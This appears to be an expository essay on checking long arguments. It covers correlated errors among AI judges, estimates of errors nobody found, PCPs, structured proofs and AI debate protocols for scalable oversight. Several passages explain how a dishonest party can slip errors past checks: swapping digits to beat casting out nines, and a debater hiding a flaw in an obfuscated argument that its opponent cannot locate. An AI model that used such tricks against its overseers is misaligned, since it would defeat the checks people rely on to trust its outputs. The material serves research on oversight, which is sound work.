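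Using several AI models as checkers also works best when their mistakes are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

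Researchers sometimes express this overlap as a number of effective votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their votes carry roughly as much information as those of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independence predicts less than one. However, "wrong" here meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

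Newer models' errors can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

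Adding a checker that makes different mistakes may not help if it makes too many. Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models tended to make different mistakes, and adding five of them to a panel of six strong models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

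Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a test like Knight and Leveson's on programs written by twelve AI models, most of them small or fairly old. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The programs' failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest the problem permits.

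A second review usually adds more when it comes from a different model than when the same model runs again. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. Some of that gap may come from differences in how many errors each model finds.

In a more encouraging example, Litvak (2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. But if the eleven systems in the main results had missed errors independently, there would have been less than a 2% chance that even one error escaped them all, and seven did. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. Like Heartbleed's reviewer, the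 AI systems had trouble noticing that something was missing.

The eleven systems made about 3,600 comments in all, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

An editor can estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting some. Suppose the editor adds 20 errors to a report, and the checker finds 15 of them, along with 12 errors that were already there. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the checker has found about 75% of the real ones too. The report therefore had about 12 / 0.75 = 16 real errors, and about four remain.

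The result depends heavily on which errors the editor plants. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI systems found nearly all of them, and Litvak had to write harder ones. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted errors, including 67% of those in formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references. Nobody knows whether real papers contain the same mix of errors.

Planted errors are better for identifying a very poor checker than for measuring exactly how many errors a checker catches. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the two best systems found between 61% and 81% of the errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, while two others found less than 3%. Planting different errors might change the exact figures, but it probably wouldn't close the gap between the best and worst systems.

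Another method compares what two reviewers find. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are in both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are also two thirds of all the errors, there are 15 in total. The reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors between them, so we expect that they both missed one.

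In 1975, the mathematician George Pólya suggested a way to estimate the total number of errors in a text from the errors two reviewers find. Klazar (2025) gives the general formula in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If the reviewers find a and b errors, with c in common, the estimated total is ab/c. Klazar proves that when there are many errors and the reviewers are independent with fixed detection rates, the estimate is very likely to be close to the true total in percentage terms.

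The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- **The reviewers work independently.** If they copy from each other or share a blind spot, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.
- **The errors are about equally easy to find.** If both reviewers find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the estimate is again too low.
- **Every reported error is real.** Suppose each reviewer in the example also raises three false alarms, all different. The lists now have 15 and 13 entries, and the estimate jumps to 15 × 13 / 8, or about 24.

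Shared blind spots can make the method dangerously underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose a long document has 1,000 errors, and two AI checkers each miss 8% of them. If both miss the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their misses were independent, as Hossain and colleagues found among AI judges, about 49 errors escape both. Each checker finds 920 errors, with 889 in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 920 × 920 / 889, or about 952. Together they have found 951, so the estimate implies that only one error remains, when about 49 do.

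The formula is also little help with an argument that might have a single fatal flaw. *Context Engineering* (2026) notes that it is undefined whenever the two lists have nothing in common, so it gives no estimate if neither reviewer finds anything (0 × 0 / 0).

### When the author knows the checks

An author who knows that a reader will cast out nines can get a wrong answer past the check by swapping two digits of the correct one. The reader can also cast out elevens, by alternately adding and subtracting the digits from right to left and taking the remainder after division by 11. For 347 × 268, the factors give 6 and 4, and their product, 24, leaves a remainder of 2. The correct answer, 92,996, also gives 2, but 92,969 gives 8, so the reader catches the swap.

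The author can get around this too by swapping digits two places apart. The swap changes the number by a multiple of 99, so the wrong answer 92,699 passes both checks.

The reader does better by choosing a divisor at random from the 168 primes below 1,000 after the author has written down the answer. If the right and wrong answers both have at most five digits, they differ by less than 100,000, and a number that small has at most six different prime factors. Any wrong answer therefore passes the test for at most 6 of the 168 primes, or less than 4%. As in an error-spreading encoding, one error makes nearly every possible test fail, and knowing the method doesn't help the author.

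This works because arithmetic fixes what the remainder should be for every prime. Most cross-checks on an argument have no such guarantee, because they test only its conclusion or selected parts, and an error elsewhere may not affect them. A true conclusion can pass every test of special cases, units and known results even if the argument for it is worthless, and a false one can pass if its author knows which tests to expect. If readers of a formula for the sum of the first n squares always try n = 1 and n = 2, its author can offer n(3n − 1)/2, which is false in general but correct in both cases. More readers trying the same two cases would learn nothing new, whereas each new run of a PCP verifier at least halves the chance that a false claim survives.

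## Can prose be rewritten so that errors spread?

Nobody knows how to turn an informal argument into a PCP, and there is a short argument that the known method can't do it:

1. A PCP starts from a fixed checking procedure that a machine can run.
2. It turns the record of that run into algebra, so that each part of the encoding depends on the whole record.
3. Nobody knows how to describe a person's judgment that a step "seems right" as such a procedure.
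4. So the construction has nothing to work on.

The first two claims are mathematical. The third is easier to doubt, because a description of human judgment may not be necessary.

### Turning a record into algebra

A computer can record every intermediate value as it runs a program that checks a proof. The claim that the proof is correct then becomes the claim that there is a record that follows the program's rules at every line and ends in "accept".

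Take a tiny program that starts with 1 and doubles it twice. The honest record is 1, 2, 4. A cheat who wants the answer 5 writes 1, 2, 5, which breaks the doubling rule once. Exactly one polynomial of degree 2 or less passes through each set of three values at x = 1, 2 and 3. It is T(x) = (x² − x + 2)/2 for the honest record and T(x) = x² − 2x + 2 for the cheat's. The encoding lists the polynomial's values at many more places:

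| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest record | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 22 |
| Cheat's record | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 26 | 37 |

Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at two places at most, so these differ everywhere after x = 2. Two different million-entry records give polynomials that agree at fewer than a million places. If each encoding lists 100 million values, the two encodings differ in more than 99% of them.

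The verifier has no honest encoding to compare with, so it tests the rule instead. "Each entry is twice the one before" means that T(x + 1) − 2T(x) is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, and a polynomial with those zeros is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2). For the honest record,

T(x + 1) − 2T(x) = −½ × (x − 1)(x − 2).

For the cheat's record, the left side is −(x − 1)(x − 3), which isn't a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2). The author has to name the multiplier in advance, and the verifier then tests the equation at one random x. Whatever number the cheat names, the two sides agree at no more than two places. With 1,000 places to choose from, the verifier catches the cheat at least 99.8% of the time. (A real verifier also checks the starting value and tests whether the author's table really comes from a polynomial of low degree.)

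The verifier may well have tested the doubling rule at x = 500, although the record has only three entries. It can do this because the rule is an equation, which can be evaluated at any x. A three-step argument in prose has no step 500, so a reader can judge only the steps it contains, such as whether "Priya is a barrister" supports "Priya has a law degree".

Irit Dinur's later proof of the PCP theorem, outlined in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, spreads errors differently but also needs exact rules. It starts from a network in which every line has a list of the colour pairs allowed at its ends. Each round builds a somewhat larger network. If the claim is false, each round also at least doubles the minimum share of lines whose rules a colouring must break, until that share reaches a fixed level. If the share starts at one in a million, 20 rounds are enough. The new lists in each round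 are computed from the old ones, so somebody has to supply exact lists at the start.

### Why row and column totals are not enough

A simpler idea is to add checksums, like the totals in an account book. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with a total for each row and each column. If one of the million cells is wrong, two of the 2,000 totals will not match, one for its row and one for its column.

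A reader who checks one total at random therefore has to add up 1,000 cells, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. A reader who could recognise a wrong cell on sight would have the same chance after reading 1,000 random cells. The totals help readers who can't do that, but they don't reduce the amount of reading needed to find the error.

A cheat can also falsify cells without changing any of the 2,000 totals, by adding £5 to one cell, subtracting £5 from another in the same row, and doing the reverse in the same two columns of a different row.

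Random sums, like those in a PCP, would expose errors much better, but a reader would have to read about 500,000 cells to add up a random half of them. In a PCP, the author writes the sums down in advance, and the verifier can test them because they obey exact rules.

A chapter summary is probably the closest thing in an essay to a total. If one step of the chapter is wrong, the summary can stay the same, because no rule determines what it should contain. Two good summaries of the same chapter may not share a sentence, so a reader can't treat a difference between them as a sign of error.

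### Human judgment as a black box

A verifier may not need a description of human judgment if it can consult a person. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, model a person as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step without revealing how it reached the answer. The rest of the procedure can then be exact. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Most of the plan is routine, but one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and the verifier would ask a person which studies have them.

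The algebra can encode everything the program does before and after it consults the person, but the person is a black box, so there is no equation for how the question leads to the answer. So, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, an earlier protocol built on the PCP theorem doesn't apply when the computation uses a black box.

For some oracles, no other construction can work either. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved this for a random oracle, which answers each new question by tossing a coin and repeats its answer if asked again. They have two results, in which t is the number of steps an ordinary check takes:

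- **Checking proofs:** Some claims have ordinary proofs that a machine can check in about t steps, but no PCP verifier can check these claims by reading far fewer than t bits of a proof. This holds even if the verifier can consult the oracle many more than t times.
- **Checking computations:** Some computations take about t steps, and no PCP verifier can confirm their results in far fewer.

"Far fewer" here means a number that becomes a negligible fraction of t as t grows, but an ordinary PCP verifier reads a fixed number of bits no matter how long the proof is.

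An example with t = 1,000 shows the idea behind the first result. Suppose the claim is that some 1,000-bit password makes the oracle answer 0 to all 1,000 numbered questions about it, and suppose exactly one password does. The ordinary proof is that password. If we change one of the oracle's answers about that password from 0 to 1, the claim becomes false, so a verifier that rarely asks about the password can't reliably tell the true claim from the false one.

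To ask about the password, the verifier has to find it. Suppose the verifier reads 100 bits of the proof and asks the oracle a million questions. For any given coin tosses, it can ask at most 2^100 × 1,000,000 different questions across all possible proofs, or about 2^120. There are 2^1000 possible passwords, so for nearly all of them, no proof could lead the verifier to ask about the password.

Chiesa and Liu also proved that the result about proofs holds for two oracles with more structure, one based on random groups and one on random low-degree polynomials. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) extended both random-oracle results to verifiers that question the author over several rounds. The extended results hold even if the verifier only has to withstand cheaters with limited computing power.

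None of these theorems is about people, whose judgments have many patterns that a random oracle's answers lack. Chiesa and Liu suggest that PCPs may be possible if a verifier can learn an oracle from a few questions, but leave open exactly which oracles allow PCPs. Hall-Andersen and Nielsen point out in *On Valiant's Conjecture* that the theorem shows only that *not all* statements about a random oracle have such proofs, so particular statements still might.

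The theorems do rule out a method that works for every black box. A PCP for human judgment would therefore have to exploit some regularity in how people judge, and nobody has found a suitable one.

Efficient checks exist for oracles with the right regularity. Chen and colleagues describe one for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, in which the verifier queries the oracle only once and is safe against cheats with limited computing power. But it makes that query at a random point, usually one that never came up in the computation, like x = 500 in the doubling example.

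Barbara and colleagues mention another kind of oracle, which combines random answers with digital signatures. A human judge could also sign verdicts, and a short proof might then show that the judge had approved all 1,000 steps of an argument, but the judge would first have to read every step.

### When a few wrong judgments don't matter

Consulting a person about a small sample of questions can work if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when up to some fraction ε of the person's answers change. Chen and colleagues describe a method in which the author commits to a list of all the answers and proves, by ordinary means, that they lead to the claimed result. The verifier then asks the person a random sample of the questions. If the claimed result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, so a sample of a few times 1/ε questions will probably include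 a wrong answer.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to do this when the author is an AI model running on the verifier's own machine. The verifier saves the model's state and restores it before each question. The model then can't adjust one answer to fit another, so the verifier can treat its answers as if the model had written them all down in advance.

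A conjunctive argument isn't robust. If it has 1,000 steps and one person judges each, changing a single verdict changes the result. That makes ε less than 1/1,000, so the verifier has to ask about nearly every step.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This doesn't help if the extra people judge the same steps. Suppose 101 people judge each of the 1,000 steps, and all of them reject the one flawed step. A cheat has to falsify only 51 of the 101,000 verdicts to turn that rejection into an approval. That is about one verdict in 1,980, so the verifier has to sample about twice as many verdicts as the argument has steps.

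### Replacing the judge with a model

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also considers the reply that human judgment is itself a computation. If so, a description of it exists in principle, although nobody currently knows one. The post notes that breaking an AI's work into steps people can judge might still make the work far too long to write out.

A more practical version of this reply is to train an AI model to predict the judge's verdicts. The model is a long list of numbers with exact rules for combining them, so a PCP could encode its run. The third claim in the argument against PCPs for prose would no longer apply. But the PCP would certify only that the model accepts the steps, not that they are valid.

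Guan and colleagues ran an experiment with a small program that identifies a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right only 59.4% of the time. They asked whether the program would give a particular digit for most of the roughly 67 million six-pixel views of an image. The verifier confirmed the majority answer after running the program about 80 times. This worked because the result was very robust. Around 30% of the program's answers would have had to change before the majority did.

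Guan and colleagues used images for which the majority had picked the right digit. If an equally large majority had picked the wrong digit, the verifier would have confirmed it with the same confidence.

The same problem arises with arguments. Suppose a model flags 80% of flawed steps and 2% of sound ones. It would pass the flawed step in a fifth of arguments that contain exactly one, and a perfect PCP would then certify the mistake. It would also flag about 20 steps in a typical sound argument of 1,000 steps. If the rules allow 20 flags, one real flaw can easily be among them. If they allow none, the author has to reword every flagged step until the model passes it, including any step that really is flawed.

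The PCP certificate also saves only computing time, since someone who has the model can run it on all 1,000 steps. It doesn't establish whether the model's verdicts are right, which is the harder question. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes this point about the caffeine review. An AI model could predict what an expert would say about each study, but it is unclear why anyone should trust the result without checking the predictions.

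### Lamport's structured proofs

Even if authors can't make errors spread, they can rewrite prose to make it easier to check. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) recommends replacing paragraphs with numbered steps, each followed by a justification that names the facts it uses. A complicated justification becomes its own list of steps one level down.

Lamport's example is a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. It shows that if a function's slope is positive throughout an interval, the function is increasing there. Spivak takes two points in the interval, a and b, with a < b. By the Mean Value Theorem, the slope somewhere between them equals the average slope, (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). That slope is positive, so f(b) is greater than f(a).

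Rewriting this proof exposes two omissions. First, the sentence that opens it, "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b", needs a justification once it becomes a numbered step, but it can't have one because Spivak's definition allows intervals with fewer than two points. Spivak should have explained that it is enough to prove f(b) > f(a) for any such pair, because that is what "increasing" means. Second, the Mean Value Theorem requires the function to be continuous, which follows from a theorem 36 pages earlier that Spivak doesn't cite here.

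Both omissions are slips that an experienced reader repairs without noticing. Readers of Baker's proof filled in a missing claim in the same way, but that claim was false.

Lamport also requires every list of steps to end by deriving the statement the list is meant to prove. In a proof by cases, this last step has to show why the cases cover every possibility. The false argument that no number is greater than its square would have failed at that step.

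Structured proofs make many flaws easier to see once a reader reaches them, but they don't guarantee that anyone will. Lamport says they make eliminating errors "possible, not inevitable". He rediscovered an error in a well-known topology textbook only when he wrote out a structured version of the proof. A mathematician who tried to find the same error this way failed at first, and succeeded only when he typed up his proof to send to Lamport.

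The format does less to help readers find a flaw. Suppose a proof has ten main steps, each with ten substeps, and each of those has ten substeps of its own. If one of the 1,000 lowest-level steps is flawed, checking one at random will still find it only one time in 1,000. A reader who could always tell which branch contained the flaw would need to examine only 30 statements, ten at each level. But a statement can be true even if the proof below it is flawed, so the reader usually can't tell which branch to follow without help from someone who knows, such as an opponent in a debate.

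Readers may also never read the lower levels of a structured proof. Lamport once submitted a paper with long structured proofs, and the editor had to find another referee because none of the first reviewers had read the proofs.

### Stating premises and reusing claims

An author can go further and list every premise and definition that a step relies on. Barkallah and colleagues use a format like this for AI checkers, which examine one assertion at a time along with its stated context. The checker can take a cited theorem as true, but it must confirm that each of the theorem's assumptions holds and that its definitions match. If a term has different meanings in different places, the checker must reject the proof rather than infer the intended meaning.

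These rules would have required the last step of the railway station argument to cite "within two miles" and "within a ten-minute walk" side by side.

Stating premises explicitly can make a flaw easier to see and sometimes more likely to be sampled. A random sample of 20 steps out of 1,000 hardly ever includes both of two conflicting steps. If a single step has to state both premises, the sample has a 1 in 50 chance of including that step. A flaw that was always within one step already had a 1 in 50 chance of being sampled, and listing premises doesn't improve it.

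Reusing a claim in many places comes closest to spreading an error through an argument. If 40 of the 1,000 steps rely on the same false lemma, a random sample of 20 steps has a 56% chance of including at least one of them.

A step can use a false lemma correctly. If the lemma states that every number of some kind is even, the step "this number is of that kind, so it is even" is valid. A reader who takes the lemma as given will see nothing wrong in any of the 40 steps. In a PCP, a false entry makes the tests fail, so the verifier doesn't have to determine that the entry is false.

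Reusing a lemma therefore makes the consequences of an error easier to reach, but it may not make the error easier to see. Reuse helps most when some of the uses lead to an obviously wrong result. If two of the 40 uses do, a sample of 20 steps has about a 6% chance of including at least one of those two or the faulty step in the lemma's own proof, compared with 2% for the faulty step alone.

### Formalizing the whole argument

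Full formalization removes the need to sample steps, because a machine can check every one. Someone could then encode the formal proof as a PCP, but this has little benefit if a computer can check the whole proof in reasonable time.

Lamport predicted in 2011 that machine-checked proofs would take decades to become as easy to write as careful informal ones. AI has since made formalization much quicker, as the 11-day formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim they care about.

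In mathematics, checking that a formal statement means the right thing can be a small task. Lamport needed only 19 lines to define intervals, limits, continuity and the derivative formally, starting from the real numbers and ordinary arithmetic. To check the formal version of Spivak's result, a reader can compare those lines and the theorem's statement with the textbook. The reader also has to accept two textbook theorems and five simple facts about real numbers, all of which Lamport assumed without proof.

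An argument about the world usually leaves the reader much more to judge. Formalizing the step about Priya requires an extra premise about barristers, and a machine can't check whether that premise is true. If each of 1,000 steps in a policy report needs a premise like this, a machine can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but a reader who spot-checks them would probably still miss a single false one.

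## Using an opponent to find the flaw

If a long policy report has one false premise, an opponent who knows which one it is can point to it, so the reader has only that premise to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but gained enormous power by putting a few key phrases into the long New York State laws he drafted. The legislators who passed the laws didn't realise how much power those phrases gave him, but a rival with the same legal skill could have shown them.

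### Halving a 1,000-step argument

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Suppose Alice defends a 1,000-step argument with one flawed step, and Bob attacks it. Bob says whether the flaw is in the first 500 steps or the last 500, then which half of those 500 contains it, and so on. The disputed part shrinks like this:

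1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds one step is left, and the judge checks it. Random sampling would need 950 checks for a 95% chance of finding the same step. A million-step argument needs only 20 rounds. If the argument has no flaw, Bob can lead the judge only to a correct step, and Alice wins.

This works only if Bob can tell which half is bad. If he has a 90% chance of being right in each round, he reaches the flaw in about 35% of debates. If he guesses, his chance is 1 in 1,024, about the same as if the judge had picked one step at random. The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw.

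### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics questions, such as problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. One person defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, including giving vague answers and changing the meanings of words, and Barnes and Christiano designed rules to prevent these tricks.

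One rule, meant for AI debaters, lets Bob question a saved copy of Alice that doesn't know which part of her argument he is now disputing. In the railway station argument, Bob could ask one copy what "near" means in step 2 and another what it means in step 5. Another rule lets him accept each of Alice's claims but argue that together they don't support her answer.

Barnes and Christiano had no rule that worked against obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments whose conclusion both sides know is false, but neither side can say which step is wrong. In the physics debates, checking every claim seemed to be the only reliable way to find the flaw. Even in the first few rounds, the honest debater couldn't tell which half of the argument contained it. Carlos Simpson was in a similar position when he could refute Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem but couldn't find the error in their proof.

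Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Suppose Alice says it is prime because it has no factor between 1 and some number X, and none between X and itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and find a factor in about 2,000 rounds.

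They doubt this particular argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. So if nobody has found an error in that proof, that is good evidence that it is right, but failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that there are none.

The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and depended on many claims all being true. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The biggest disagreement over any claim the judge might have to decide was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

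They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would find its flaws. An argument meets this condition if it is small enough to search, or if it fails only when it has many flaws. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Writing out every step

One way to stop Alice from hiding a flaw is to make her write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this method, called doubly-efficient debate, in three steps:

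1. Alice writes out every step, each simple enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

The judge checks only one step, however long the argument is. Bob may have to examine every step, but he can predict the judge's verdict on each, so he can find any flaw. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the honest debater can win with little more computing than the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper extends this to judges whose answers vary from one occasion to the next, and its authors checked that theorem in Lean. The guarantee depends on how well Bob predicts the judge.

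The complete argument may also be far too long. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. Alice could reduce the total to 2,000 by writing only her own 1,000 steps and explaining only the one Bob chooses, but she can obfuscate again if Bob can't tell which step is wrong without seeing the explanations.

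*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. For RSA-2048, he might secretly multiply two other large primes and ask her whether the product has a factor below a certain number. If she can't tell, she has no good reason to be sure about RSA-2048 either. The paper gives examples where this approach works and others where it fails.

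### Letting Bob be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states the probability that it is right.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her answer into smaller claims.
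3. Bob gives a probability for each smaller claim.
4. The rules compare these probabilities with the one Bob gave for the answer. Alice gains points if they imply a mistake in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that claim in place of the answer.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it. The verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities in the scoring.

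Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice can make up for points she lost earlier. She also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is probably right.

Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer and supports it with ten claims. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob can rate the answer at 0% and each claim at 90%. If Alice picks a claim, says that 90% is too low and sends it to the judge, the claim is true nine times in ten and she gains 0.1. The other time she loses 0.9. On average she gains

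0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high also earns her nothing on average, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her.

Brown-Cohen and Irving's theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** If Alice is right, can answer every claim in her argument and has a stable argument, she can secure a certain minimum score whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** If Alice often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score below that minimum, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

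The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice might still give a wrong answer to one of them without being caught. Bob's strategy needs a limited amount of computing relative to Alice's, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of claims per round. The proof also uses the correct answers to build the strategy, so it shows that a good Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to train one.

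Bob also needs to know what Alice knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes Alice and Bob have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that it can fail if Alice is stronger.

### What makes an argument stable

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its claims can't change the probability of its conclusion very much. Suppose an argument has 100 claims, all true, and Bob rates each at 99% instead of 100%. The effect on the conclusion depends on how many claims it needs and on whether the supposed errors tend to occur together:

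| What the conclusion needs | Its probability if errors are independent | Its lowest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims | 37% | 0% |
| Any 60 claims | Almost 100% | 97.6% |

The 37% is 0.99 to the power of 100. Bob gets 0% by saying that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be it. He gets 97.6% by saying that there is a 2.4% chance that 41 randomly chosen claims are false, and that otherwise all are true.

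An honest Alice can lose her advantage if her argument is unstable. If she needs all 100 claims, Bob can rate her correct answer at 0% while being only one percentage point off on each claim. She knows he is badly wrong about the answer, but she can win very little on any claim she picks. If any 60 claims are enough, Bob must rate at least one claim at 59% or lower to rate the answer at 0%. Alice can pick that claim and win much more.

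### The error in the first theorem

The main theorem in the June 2025 preprint was false because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors on the corrected paper, dated July 2026.

The first definition used conditional probabilities, such as the probability that claim 2 is true if claim 1 is false. An argument was stable if slight errors in all of these probabilities hardly changed the conclusion. But Bob can be very wrong about a case he says is rare and still be only slightly wrong about each claim overall.

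In the argument where any 60 of 100 true claims are enough, Bob might want to rate the conclusion at 90%. If he treats the claims as independent, he has to rate each at about 66%, which is 34 points too low. He can instead say that claim 1 has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, so are the other 99. This puts the conclusion at 90% and each claim only 10 points too low, so Alice has much less to gain by challenging one.

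The corrected definition uses each claim's overall probability and allows for errors that occur together, as in the last column of the table. It assigns each argument a number, ρ. If every claim's probability is off by at most some small amount, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ times that amount. For the argument that needs all 100 claims, ρ is 100. For the one that needs any 60, ρ is 100/41, or about 2.4.

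Barnes had objected online in 2025 that the original definition ruled out too many honest arguments, but she was judging the theorem's usefulness rather than checking its proof.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler method for the same class of problems. Bob first calculates ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her claims at random, giving more weight to claims that matter more, and the debate continues with that claim.

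For example, suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her view, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding a mistake. If she had listed only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn her majority, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would reject that argument as too sensitive to a single mistake.

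Bob needs to know how the papers combine to support the conclusion, but not which papers are wrong. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one in prover-estimator debate holds only on average across questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy no matter what the other does.

The method can still take many debates. If ρ is at most 4 in each of five rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a wrong answer, and about 3,100 debates raise that chance to 95%. That is still far less work than checking all of the roughly 9.5 billion possible final claims that five rounds of 99 claims each can lead to.

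For a conjunctive argument, the method is no better than a random spot-check. When Alice splits 1,000 steps in half and needs both halves to be right, ρ is 2. After ten rounds, Bob's guaranteed chance of reaching the flaw is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, about the same as when he guessed.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if human judgment is a black box. They count Bob's own knowledge of the judge's verdicts as questions put to the black box, so their proof doesn't apply to an expert who recognises a bad step for some other reason. Heawood, for example, could point a judge directly to Kempe's last colour swap because he had a map on which it failed.

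### Experiments with AI debaters

Most experiments with AI debaters test whether debate helps a judge choose the right answer, which is easier to measure than whether the debaters find a flawed step. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words.

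Reading a debate raised the share of people who picked the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement is substantial, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be defending either statement, didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

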